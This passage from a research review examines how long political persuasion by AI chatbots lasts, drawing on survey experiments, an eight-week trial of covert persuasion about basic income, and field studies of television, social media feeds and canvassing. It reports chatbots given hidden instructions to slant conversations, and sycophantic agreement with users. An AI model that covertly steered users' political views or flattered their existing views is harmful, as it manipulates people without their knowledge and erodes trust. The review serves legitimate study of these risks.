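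The percentages range from 2% to over 100%, but most of the variation comes from small samples and wide intervals. The large UK experiment gives the best estimate for one month. For longer periods, the best figure is the 14% after a median of ten months in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Neither figure necessarily applies to a slight political lean in an ordinary chatbot answer.

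Newer models seem to produce larger immediate effects. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Chatbots arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) had found no clear difference between chatbot and video using an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

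The 20.3-point figure can't be compared directly with the UK result of about 9 because Chen and colleagues counted people as either in favour or not, so someone who moved from neutral to slightly in favour counted as a full convert. They also found that an instruction to rely on information, taken from the UK study, gave no overall advantage and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so findings about one model's methods may not apply to the next. The team measured these outcomes immediately after the conversation, so the results show that the initial effect has grown but not how fast it fades.

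### Chatbots without an instruction to persuade

Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the experiments in which the chatbot wasn't told to persuade anyone, whose effects tend to be smaller. In the study by Shu and colleagues, GPT-4o's history summaries moved opinions by 0.14 SD, less than half the effect of the openly persuasive conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues. Shu and colleagues didn't follow up with participants later, so their study can't show how long the effect lasted.

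The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, gives some reason to expect such effects to fade quickly. It holds that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about the arguments for them. Sheen applies this to chatbots, arguing that a conversation should produce more durable change than passive reading because it makes people state their views and answer objections. By the same reasoning, Ruth would soon lose any impression left by the order of facts in a summary she skimmed.

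The UK results don't support this prediction. If active discussion made attitudes more durable, the conversation should have kept a larger share of its effect than the 200-word message, but it kept a smaller one. This may be because the conversations involved less active thinking than the theory assumes. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the median participant typed 68 words and received 614, so most of the activity was reading. The message in the UK study was openly persuasive, and its readers had just written down their own opinion on the issue, so it is still unclear whether a slant that readers don't notice would last as long.

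The US election experiment provides some evidence about the effects of a chatbot agreeing with its user. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Harris supporters rated theirs higher by nearly the same amount when they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. Most participants already put their likelihood at 100, and among the rest the differences were 4 to 5 points. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no clear overall effect of this kind. The US result suggests that agreement can make people more willing to act on a view without changing the view. A study of sycophancy should therefore ask about voting and other political activity as well as opinions.

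Findings about how long a persuasive chatbot's effect lasts may not apply to a sycophantic one. A persuaded person returns to friends, news sources and habits that support the old opinion, which may help restore it, while a person whose chatbot agreed with them returns to surroundings that often support the strengthened opinion. The sycophantic chatbot's effect could plausibly last longer, but testing this would require following up with people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot and people who had talked to a neutral one.

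### Who returns for the follow-up

Dropout before the follow-up can distort the estimate of persistence. In Sheen's study, 499 of the 632 participants answered after one week, 449 after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen. If the 45% who had dropped out by week eighteen had kept none of the effect, the average effect for the whole group would be a little over half the average among those who answered.

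Lin and colleagues made a similar calculation, assuming that the 16% of US participants who did not return had gone back to exactly their original preferences. This lowered the estimated persistence from 34% to 25%. They took the check from a trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which chatbots argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. The assumption is cautious but not the worst case, because some of the missing participants may have ended up further from the chatbot's position than they began.

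Dropout is more damaging when it differs between groups. If irritated people leave the chatbot group while nobody leaves the control group, the remaining chatbot users will look more persuaded than the full group was. In the UK experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group but before giving their second answer, and there was some evidence that the rate varied between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing second answer with that person's first answer. In the first experiment, this lowered GPT-4o's estimated overall effect from 8.43 to 8.15 points.

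In the US election experiment, people were about equally likely to return whichever candidate their chatbot had supported. This supports the comparison between the two groups, but both had talked to a persuasive chatbot. If people who disliked the experience left both groups at the same rate, the groups would stay balanced while losing their least persuadable members. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee raised the related concern that people willing to continue might also be more open to language models. Comparing dropout rates with a group that used no chatbot would help to reveal this, because people in that group would be leaving for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

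### What participants think the study wants

Participants may guess the purpose of a study and give the answer they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. The standard design makes this more likely because participants answer the same question twice within minutes, with an argument in between. A control group shows how answers change when people are simply asked twice, but not how much of the chatbot group's change is a demand effect, because only the chatbot group has heard an argument that could suggest which answer the researchers want.

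Accounts of the US election experiment differ on what participants knew. Nature Asia (2025) describes them as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers report telling US participants that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral. After three rounds of praise for one candidate, many participants had probably realized that the AI was trying to persuade them. What people believe about an AI's motives can change how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased.

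A demand effect would also distort estimates of persistence. Suppose that 2 of the 8.80 points in the first set of UK conversations came from politeness that had disappeared a month later. The real immediate effect would be 6.80 points, and the 3.17 points still present would be 47% of it instead of 36%, so the real effect would fade more slowly than it appeared to. The number of points remaining at the follow-up is more reliable than the percentage, although some participants may still remember which answers seemed to be expected.

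Other parts of the procedure could make an effect last longer or shorter than it would in ordinary life. After giving their second answer, participants in the UK study wrote an explanation of any change in their views. Putting a new opinion into words may strengthen it, and chatbot users seldom have to do this. The debrief could weaken an effect, because participants in the US experiment learned from it that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and that they should not treat its messages as impartial advice. Follow-up surveys can also act as reminders. At one week, Sheen asked people in the chatbot groups about the AI they had talked to, which may have refreshed their memory before the surveys at seven and eighteen weeks.

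Payment affects how much attention people give to the conversation. UK participants could collect their fee after two turns but continued for an average of seven turns and nine minutes, so many seem to have found it interesting. Still, they had signed up for a paid study, passed a writing test and set aside time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may not choose such demanding political discussions outside a survey. In ordinary use, Ruth can close the window or ask about something else. Results from paid volunteers therefore show the effect of a completed conversation, and multiplying them by the number of chatbot users would greatly overstate the effect on a population.

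### Why one lasting effect does not establish accumulation

Even a perfect follow-up of one conversation can't show whether the effects of further conversations would add up. The UK result, 8.80 points with 36% left after a month, is consistent with two outcomes for a person who has a similar conversation every month. If each conversation adds a full 8.80 points to whatever remains, and every effect keeps shrinking to 36% of its size each month, the total will approach 8.80 / (1 − 0.36), or 13.8 points. But later conversations may only restore what has faded, because they make the same case and the person has already accepted the parts they found convincing. The total would then return to 8.80 points each month and never exceed it.

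The existing data aren't enough to decide between them, even though many of the UK participants joined more than one experiment and so talked to several persuasive chatbots within a few months. The researchers assigned their issues at random from a list that balanced liberal and conservative positions, so a participant might have heard one chatbot argue for higher taxes and the next argue for tighter immigration rules. This is a sensible way to study persuasion in general, but it doesn't push participants in a consistent political direction, so the effects of repeated conversations have no common direction in which to accumulate.

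These studies also do not show whether a lasting change in one attitude is part of a change in values. The main outcome in the UK experiments was agreement with statements about the issue under discussion, and participants in the US experiment answered questions about the candidates, their intention to vote and their trust in AI. To test for such a change in values, researchers would need to measure political values at the baseline and the follow-up, with statements about subjects that the chatbot never mentioned.

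A direct test of accumulation would randomly assign people to one conversation or to several with the same political lean, then question everyone the same length of time after their last conversation. If the effects accumulate, people who had several conversations should differ more from the control group than those who had one, and part of that extra difference should remain after the conversations stop. The topics would have to vary, because repeating one argument about rents would mainly test how people respond to repetition.

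## Experiments in which people use a chatbot for days or weeks

Few researchers have randomly assigned people to different chatbots for weeks and then measured their politics. The main example is an eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, in which people used a chatbot for whatever they liked and occasionally saw an argument they hadn't asked for. Some participants also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, so the trial shows how well single-conversation experiments predict the effects of ordinary use. Most other long trials measured loneliness, trust or attachment, and are useful here mainly for their methods.

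### How the eight-week trial worked

In the summer of 2026, the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 completed a first survey and joined a chatbot service the team had built. The service offered web search and voice conversations and ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. People who used another chatbot could import a summary of what that chatbot had stored about them, so the new one could personalize its answers from the start.

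Everyone had an ordinary chatbot for the first four weeks. The researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks with it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. On 4 August the team randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- 1,422 people received a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income.
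- 1,106 people kept the ordinary version.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to mention basic income briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the user was discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. The chatbot argued against the participant's own view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant had no view. Since most participants supported basic income, the chatbot argued against it with 903 people and for it with 519.

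The researchers chose this policy because they expected opinions about it to be easy to shift. Politicians seldom discuss it, so many Americans have no firm opinion, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies might also want to promote it. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they could talk about whatever they chose. The consent form told them that they might see persuasive information.

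### How often the arguments reached people

Velez and his co-authors had expected nearly everyone in the first group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about economics to the home page for all three groups. By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60% of the first group. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken eleven more weeks.

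People in this group averaged about 65 conversations each, so the 3.4% that mentioned basic income came to roughly two per person. Only a little over half of those mentions clearly argued the assigned side. When the chatbot was supposed to oppose basic income, it often began by describing the policy's benefits. The sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

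The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities to bring up other political subjects. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. At 65 conversations per person over eight weeks, a chatbot covertly campaigning on abortion would have had about one opportunity for every 38 users.

### What changed after eight weeks

In the final survey, the researchers asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay every adult citizen about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. They averaged the three answers and counted movement toward the chatbot's side as positive.

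| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |
| Felt biased | 0.12 SD higher | 1.28 SD higher |

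The covert effect was barely significant in the preregistered one-sided test, and its 95% interval starts almost exactly at zero. The effect of the open conversation was about ten times as large and clearly different from zero.

Part of this gap arose because many people never heard the argument. Among those who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Suppose it had no effect on anyone else. The average for the whole group is then the effect on the people reached, multiplied by 0.51:

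effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

With unrounded figures, the estimate is 0.068 SD (95% interval 0.000 to 0.136). This method keeps the balance created by random assignment, but it assumes that nobody heard the argument only because the instruction was absent, which seems safe. It also assumes that the instruction had no other effect, which is less safe because some people heard only a hedged mention of basic income. If those mentions also moved people in the intended direction, the true effect on those who heard a clear argument is below 0.068 SD.

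About a factor of two in the tenfold gap therefore comes from users who never heard the argument, and about a factor of five comes from its weaker effect on those who did. Even if every user had heard the argument and responded like those who did, the effect would have been only 0.068 SD.

Some of the remaining difference may be due to effects fading over time, because people had the open conversation minutes before the survey, whereas a covert mention could have been weeks old. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation, though this comparison was not randomized.

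The seven weekly estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD. They provide little evidence about accumulation, partly because exposure was low. When only a third of the group had heard about basic income, an effect of 0.068 SD on those people would have shifted the group average by at most about 0.02 SD, roughly the standard error of each weekly estimate.

### Using old conversations to predict exposure

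Velez and colleagues also wanted to know whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. Comparing users by the number of persuasive conversations they had would have undone the random assignment. Instead, the researchers took each person's conversations from the first four weeks, before anyone had the hidden instruction, and resubmitted the opening turns to the chatbot with the instruction switched on. They then counted how often the new replies argued the assigned side.

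This replay gave every participant a predicted exposure that the trial could not have influenced, so the researchers could compare people with similar predictions who did and did not receive the instruction. The third with the highest predictions had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but their attitudes shifted no further. The instruction's effect on attitudes changed by −0.003 SD for each standard deviation increase in predicted exposure (95% interval −0.045 to 0.038).

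The test was too weak to show whether the effect grows with the number of persuasive conversations. If it had grown in exact proportion, the estimate would have been only about 0.014, smaller than its standard error of 0.021. People who gave the chatbot many openings to persuade them may also be harder to persuade because they have already thought more about the economy. A better test would randomly assign users to a chatbot that took every opening or to one that took half.

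Replay also poorly predicted how often basic income would come up. In tests before the trial, the chatbot raised the subject in 30% of replayed conversations when supporting it and 23% when opposing it, compared with 3.4% in real use. This is probably because many of the early conversations were paid tasks, some of which involved looking up economic data. The tests also understated the imbalance between the two sides. Within a week of the start, 29% of people assigned to hear arguments for basic income had encountered the subject, compared with 16% of those assigned to hear arguments against it.

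Replay could still help a company compare two versions of a model, because it shows how their answers to the same users would differ before anyone sees those answers. The company would need conversations that people had started for their own reasons.

### Whether users noticed

As the table shows, users noticed the covert persuasion slightly. Their ratings of bias shifted more than their attitudes toward basic income, so in this trial the bias question was the more sensitive test for the hidden instruction. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggest that asking about bias would still fail to detect sycophancy, perhaps because people notice slant mainly when it goes against them.

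People whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or recommend it, though they trusted it about as much as the others did. The researchers argue that this gives companies a commercial reason to limit covert persuasion. The researchers also generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that had received covert ones. A scoring model trained on people's preferences rated the covert replies 0.41 SD higher, which suggests that users would like an openly persuasive chatbot even less. In both cases the chatbot was arguing against the user's own view. A company might not lose any users if its chatbot leaned toward what they already believed.

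### How much the small effect proves

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies, and that a company would have to persuade people openly to have a meaningful effect. The first conclusion is well supported for a hidden instruction about one policy over two months. The models were capable of persuasion, since in a separate test one open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The choice of policy, the payments for regular use and the features added in September also made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. The effect would probably be even smaller on a subject where people have firm views.

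The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the trial did not test the many possibilities between 54 words in passing and a full debate. A company could also build a slant into a model through training or have it draw on biased sources, and the trial did not test either.

The September changes also affect what we can infer from the result about accumulation. They were the same for all groups, so they didn't bias the comparison, but they concentrated exposure in the last three weeks, leaving little time for effects to fade before the survey. If the same arguments had been spread more evenly, the measured effect might have been smaller. But a year at the September pace would expose people to more arguments than the trial's average suggests.

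Covert persuasion moved opponents of basic income 0.057 SD toward it, but moved supporters only 0.022 SD away. The open conversation moved supporters more, by 0.42 SD compared with 0.22 SD for opponents. The researchers did not plan this analysis, but the result fits their observation that arguments for the policy were easier to work into a conversation. A chatbot helping someone who has lost a job can mention a new benefit as a possible solution, whereas an argument against a benefit that nobody has mentioned sounds out of place. Covert persuasion may therefore favour proposals for new policies, whichever party makes them.

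The participants were more Democratic than registered voters in the three states and more likely to have voted in 2024. Democrats made up 52% of participants, compared with 39% of registered voters, and Republicans made up 16%, compared with 31%.

The largest gap is the missing follow-up survey, which the researchers had planned for four weeks after the first but cancelled because the first result was so small. Cancelling it lost little information about the covert effect, because if 40% of that effect had remained, it would have been 0.014 SD, less than the standard error of the original estimate. But 40% of the effect of the open conversation would have been 0.14 SD, easily large enough to measure, so the follow-up could have shown how long that effect lasts among people who went back to using a chatbot every day.

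### A pilot with nine weeks of follow-up

The same team did measure persistence in a pilot experiment on a different subject. In the third week of the initial period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media as good for mental health to a random half of the participants, and it gave the rest a balanced account of benefits and harms. Attitudes in the two groups differed by 0.168 SD while the instructions were active and by 0.101 SD three weeks later.

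The researchers repeated the questions in later surveys, which makes this one of the most detailed records of how a chatbot's influence fades. The table compares this record with the two hypothetical decay curves introduced earlier: Case A, in which the effect keeps fading, and Case B, in which 40% of the effect is permanent. The series starts at 0.173 because the follow-up analysis used a slightly different standard deviation.

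| Weeks after the first measurement | Measured effect (SD) | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.069 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| About 9 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.069 |

The measured effect stays close to Case B for eight weeks and then drops toward Case A. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so none is much more than one standard error from either curve. The surveys also questioned mostly the same people, so the similar results from weeks five to eight don't confirm one another as separate experiments would. The pilot shows that some of the effect lasted at least three weeks, and probably longer, but not whether any of it was permanent.

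The slanted chatbot changed what people believed about the evidence on social media without clearly changing what they wanted the government to do. It made them less likely to agree that heavy use of social media harms young people, and less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful. The second effect was still about 0.1 SD after eight weeks. Support for banning social media for children under 16, the only policy question, initially fell by 0.045 SD, which could easily be chance.

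The researchers did not register the pilot in advance. The balanced version also described harms, so some of the difference may come from people in that group becoming more worried. Because the team paid participants to discuss the subject, the pilot doesn't show how many would have raised it unprompted.

### What this implies for a slant across many topics

The pilot is a better guide than the main trial to what happens when Ruth asks a question and gets a slanted answer, because the pilot's chatbot slanted the answer the user had asked for, while the main trial's chatbot had to bring up a subject the user hadn't mentioned. The effect in the pilot was more than twice the 0.068 SD estimated for people reached in the main trial. A chatbot with a general political lean would also slant the answers users asked for, on whatever political subject they chose.

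Such a lean would still have few opportunities to influence a user. About 6% of US conversations with Claude are political. At that rate, someone who had 65 conversations in eight weeks would have about four political ones. If those were spread evenly over ten subjects, each subject would come up in about 0.4 conversations, a sixth as often as basic income in the trial, which was mentioned about twice. The effect on any one attitude would probably be too small to detect.

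Slanted answers can add up to a shift in a political value only if an answer about one subject also affects views on others. Suppose an answer about rents makes Ruth slightly more favourable to government action in general. Then every political conversation pushes her in the same direction, and the effects could add up even if she seldom discusses any one subject. The pilot gives a reason to doubt that effects spread this way, because people's beliefs about social media changed but their views on a social media policy barely did. However, a week is a short time for people to revise a policy view.

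The main trial can't answer this question because it measured views on a single policy, and the chatbot pushed different people in opposite directions. The researchers point out that outsiders could detect a broad lean more easily, since it would change the chatbot's answers on many topics. Detecting such a lean would not show how it affects users.

### What other trials add

One further trial measured political views over more than one conversation. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 Americans for two sessions two weeks apart. Most argued with a chatbot, either for their own side or for the opposing one, while 58 wrote an essay. The first session covered topics such as postal voting, and the second covered different ones, such as the war in Ukraine. People who defended their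 own view against the chatbot moved 0.20 SD further toward the other side than people who argued against their own view.

Zhu and colleagues asked some questions at the start and end of both sessions, so they could separate changes during a conversation from changes between conversations. Among people who had argued against their own view, the general tendency to see things from others' perspectives did not clearly increase during either session, but it did in the two weeks between them. A study with one survey before and one after would have missed this. The finding is tentative, because the researchers had not planned the analysis and the essay group used for comparison had only ten people. The trial also doesn't test the effect of a consistent slant, because the chatbot always took the side opposite the participant's.

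*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the main paper on a larger trial, in which about 2,000 UK adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their feelings and personal lives, and the other half debated UK policies with a chatbot that argued for each proposal. The policy group rated their support for the proposal before and after every conversation, but the paper reports only outcomes such as attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI. The support ratings could show whether people become harder to persuade over twenty debates. They are less suited to detecting a shift in values, because participants chose among 25 topics selected to be neutral between the political parties.

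The trial's method of varying the chatbot would suit a study of political slant. Kirk and colleagues controlled how strongly the chatbot sought a personal relationship with its user by adding a signal of adjustable strength to the model's internal activity. Simulated users found this signal much harder to override than a written instruction. The researchers tested five strengths and found that people liked a moderately friendly chatbot more than a cold or very friendly one. If they had tested only the two extremes, they could have concluded that friendliness made little difference. In tests, the signal also raised the share of sycophantic answers from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest, so researchers who steer one trait need to check what else has changed.

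Kirk's team also ran a version in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot on one day and answered a survey about a month later. Relationship-seeking chatbots made people 4.9 points out of 100 more inclined to believe that AI is conscious after a month of conversations, but had no clear effect in the single-day version. The effect may have built up over repeated conversations, or a single conversation may have had an effect that faded before the survey, since daily users answered right after their last conversation and the others answered about a month after theirs. Distinguishing these explanations would require randomly assigning people to the two versions and surveying everyone after the same delay, and Kirk's team did neither.

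Changes over time can also be misleading when every participant uses a chatbot. The five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues included a group whose chatbot had no memory or personal information. Most of the growth in users' closeness to the chatbot came with repeated use, but without that group the researchers might have attributed it to personalization. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and it excluded anyone who missed a session. Some of the apparent growth in closeness may therefore reflect which people were willing to talk to a chatbot five days in a row.

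In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with one of two kinds of voice. Participants discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. According to an entry on the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, these assignments had no overall effect on outcomes such as loneliness, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse. This can't show that heavy use harms people, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Researchers would face the same problem if they found that the heaviest users' political values had shifted most.

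A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), did find an effect on a different outcome, the share of people who would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI. Over the 28 days, that share rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and by 9.5 points among those free to choose their topics, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal topics. Five minutes a day changed a preference closely related to the conversations but had no measurable effect on broader outcomes. In a political trial, attitudes on the subjects discussed could likewise shift while general values stay the same, so researchers should measure both.

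The figures also show why long trials need a survey before they start. Before the first conversation, 31.6% of the personal-topic group would already have chosen an AI, compared with 20.2% of the impersonal-topic group, a larger gap than random assignment usually produces. Shi and colleagues adjusted for it, but if they had asked the question only at the end, they would have greatly overstated the effect.

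In all these trials, every participant used AI or did a substitute task, but Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days while the others carried on as usual. Loneliness rose in the first group relative to the second, and life satisfaction fell. The trial had 12,365 participants (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*), so this design is practical on a large scale. A political version could measure the total effect of regular use, including any slant shared by all the leading chatbots. Because participants chose their own tool, however, the same design could not show which chatbot caused a shift, and opposite slants in two popular products could cancel out in the average.

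## Long field experiments with television, social media and canvassing

Chatbots are too new for anyone to know what ten years of using them does to a person's politics. Researchers have had much longer to study television and social media. In randomized experiments, they have changed what people watch or scroll through for between ten days and six months. To study longer periods, they have compared places that received a television channel at different times.

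### A month of the other side's news

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative US channel, to watch its more liberal rival CNN. Kalla later worked on the eight-week chatbot trial. The two researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. They then asked people in these households whether they would watch CNN for money, and randomly assigned those who said yes to be paid or not.

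The experiment's 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). About 40% were offered $15 an hour to watch CNN, and they watched 5.8 hours of it a week for nearly four weeks, or about 22 hours in total. To be paid, they had to answer quiz questions about the programmes, and on average they got 12.4 out of 15 right. Their CNN viewing was a far larger dose than the few sentences that people typically saw in the chatbot trial.

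The researchers surveyed both groups three days after the payments stopped. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that those paid to watch CNN were 7 points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They also rated Donald Trump 3 points lower on a feeling thermometer. But their party identification didn't shift, their attitudes to policing, climate change and race were largely unchanged, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted that November. The clearest changes were in beliefs about current events that the two channels covered differently.

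Lempinen reports that these changes had faded two months later. Kalla more cautiously told Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have dissipated. Most participants had gone back to Fox by then, so researchers can't tell from the follow-up whether the effects faded through forgetting or because Fox persuaded viewers again. Broockman and Kalla think renewed persuasion matters a great deal, because a favourite channel keeps "replenishing" its viewers' beliefs.

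If they are right, opinions that look fixed may depend on a steady supply of one-sided news. This matches Case A of the accumulation model near its ceiling. A researcher could then measure accumulated influence by removing the source and seeing how far people's opinions shift. Experiments on social media have tried something similar.

### Changing a feed for weeks or months

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with feeds that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on their political knowledge, how far apart they were on issues, or their affective polarization, meaning how much more warmly they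 felt toward their own party than toward the other.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), another experiment in the same project, tested the effect of agreeable content on 23,377 users over three months. For a random half, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed, which cut their share of what users saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of the eight main political outcomes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction. They took the final measurements while the change was still in force and did not follow up later.

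Politics made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, close to the 6% of US Claude conversations that touch on politics. But the average user in the comparison group saw 267 items a day, so at that share about 18 a day would be political, while a chatbot user might have about four political conversations in two months. Reading a post takes much less attention than a conversation, but the Facebook result shows that even frequent exposure to political content doesn't guarantee a measurable shift.

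Nyhan and colleagues point out that their design can't measure the effects of earlier Facebook use or of exposure over many years. Removing some of the content that users agree with may also have less effect than adding more would. An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, tested changes in both directions.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid US users to use either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who completed the study had previously used the chronological feed. For them, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy priorities and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). For those already using the algorithm, switching it off changed the same measure by only 0.017 SD, which could easily be chance.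 That estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching it on.

The researchers think this happened because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. After the experiment, the researchers looked at what users would see with the algorithm switched off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the group that had used the algorithm for seven weeks than in the group that had not. Long-time users may therefore have kept seeing much of the same material after the algorithm was switched off.

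This would explain why experiments that remove an influence sometimes find no effect, but the evidence is incomplete. People who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that affect how easily they are persuaded. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but couldn't adjust for personality. They also didn't survey attitudes again after the experiment, so they inferred the lasting effect on opinions from what happened to long-time users and from the accounts people followed.

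Neither switch affected party identity or affective polarization. The researchers' university, St.Gallen, suggests in *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* that political identities may need much longer than a few weeks to shift. That is possible, but an experiment that finds no effect on identity can't show whether the effect is slow or absent.

Two experiments that reordered feeds to reduce hostility give a rough comparison of short and long exposure. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how prominently X showed hostile political posts to 1,256 people for ten days. This changed people's feelings toward the opposing party by about 2 points out of 100. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five new ranking methods on Facebook,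 Reddit and X for six months with 9,386 people. The new rankings reduced the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties by 1.5 points, and the effect on a broader measure was 0.027 SD.

If each week had added a lasting effect, the longer experiment should have produced a much larger change. The comparison is only suggestive, because the methods and measures differed and the longer experiment altered feeds only on desktop computers. Its survey responses also fell from 5,700 before the November election to 3,739 in January, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between groups. They suspect that the effect had levelled off by then, which would fit Case A.

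### A conversation on the doorstep

Canvassing is closer to a chatbot conversation than television is, because the canvasser can respond to what the voter says. In most election campaigns, canvassing seems to persuade almost nobody. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on contact such as visits, calls and mail, and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Nine new experiments in the paper also averaged zero. Contact long before the election sometimes had an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect faded before people voted.

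A campaign can persuade some groups even when its average effect is zero. Scholars Strategy Network's *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) describes how the campaign group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters responded. In one state, concentrating on those voters gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting.

Deep canvassing has had more lasting effects. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and encourages the voter to see the issue from someone else's position. Broockman and Kalla tested this method in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers in South Florida talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, either about prejudice against transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. The conversations about prejudice made voters markedly more positive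 about transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months.

In later experiments on immigration and transgender rights, Kalla and Broockman found that arguments alone had no effect, while the same conversations with an exchange of personal stories reduced exclusionary attitudes by about 0.08 SD for at least four months. This partly explains the contrast with election campaigns, in which canvassers usually recite reasons to vote for someone. Most voters in a general election also already have a party to guide them, whereas many have thought little about a law protecting transgender people. A chatbot's influence may also depend on whether it recites arguments or draws out the user's experiences, so a trial should record the style of conversations as well as their number.

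### When a channel reaches some towns first

Researchers can't randomly assign people to a television channel for ten years, but channels have often reached some places before others for reasons that had little to do with politics. Researchers can treat such an uneven rollout as a natural experiment, in which chance or circumstance roughly substitutes for random assignment.

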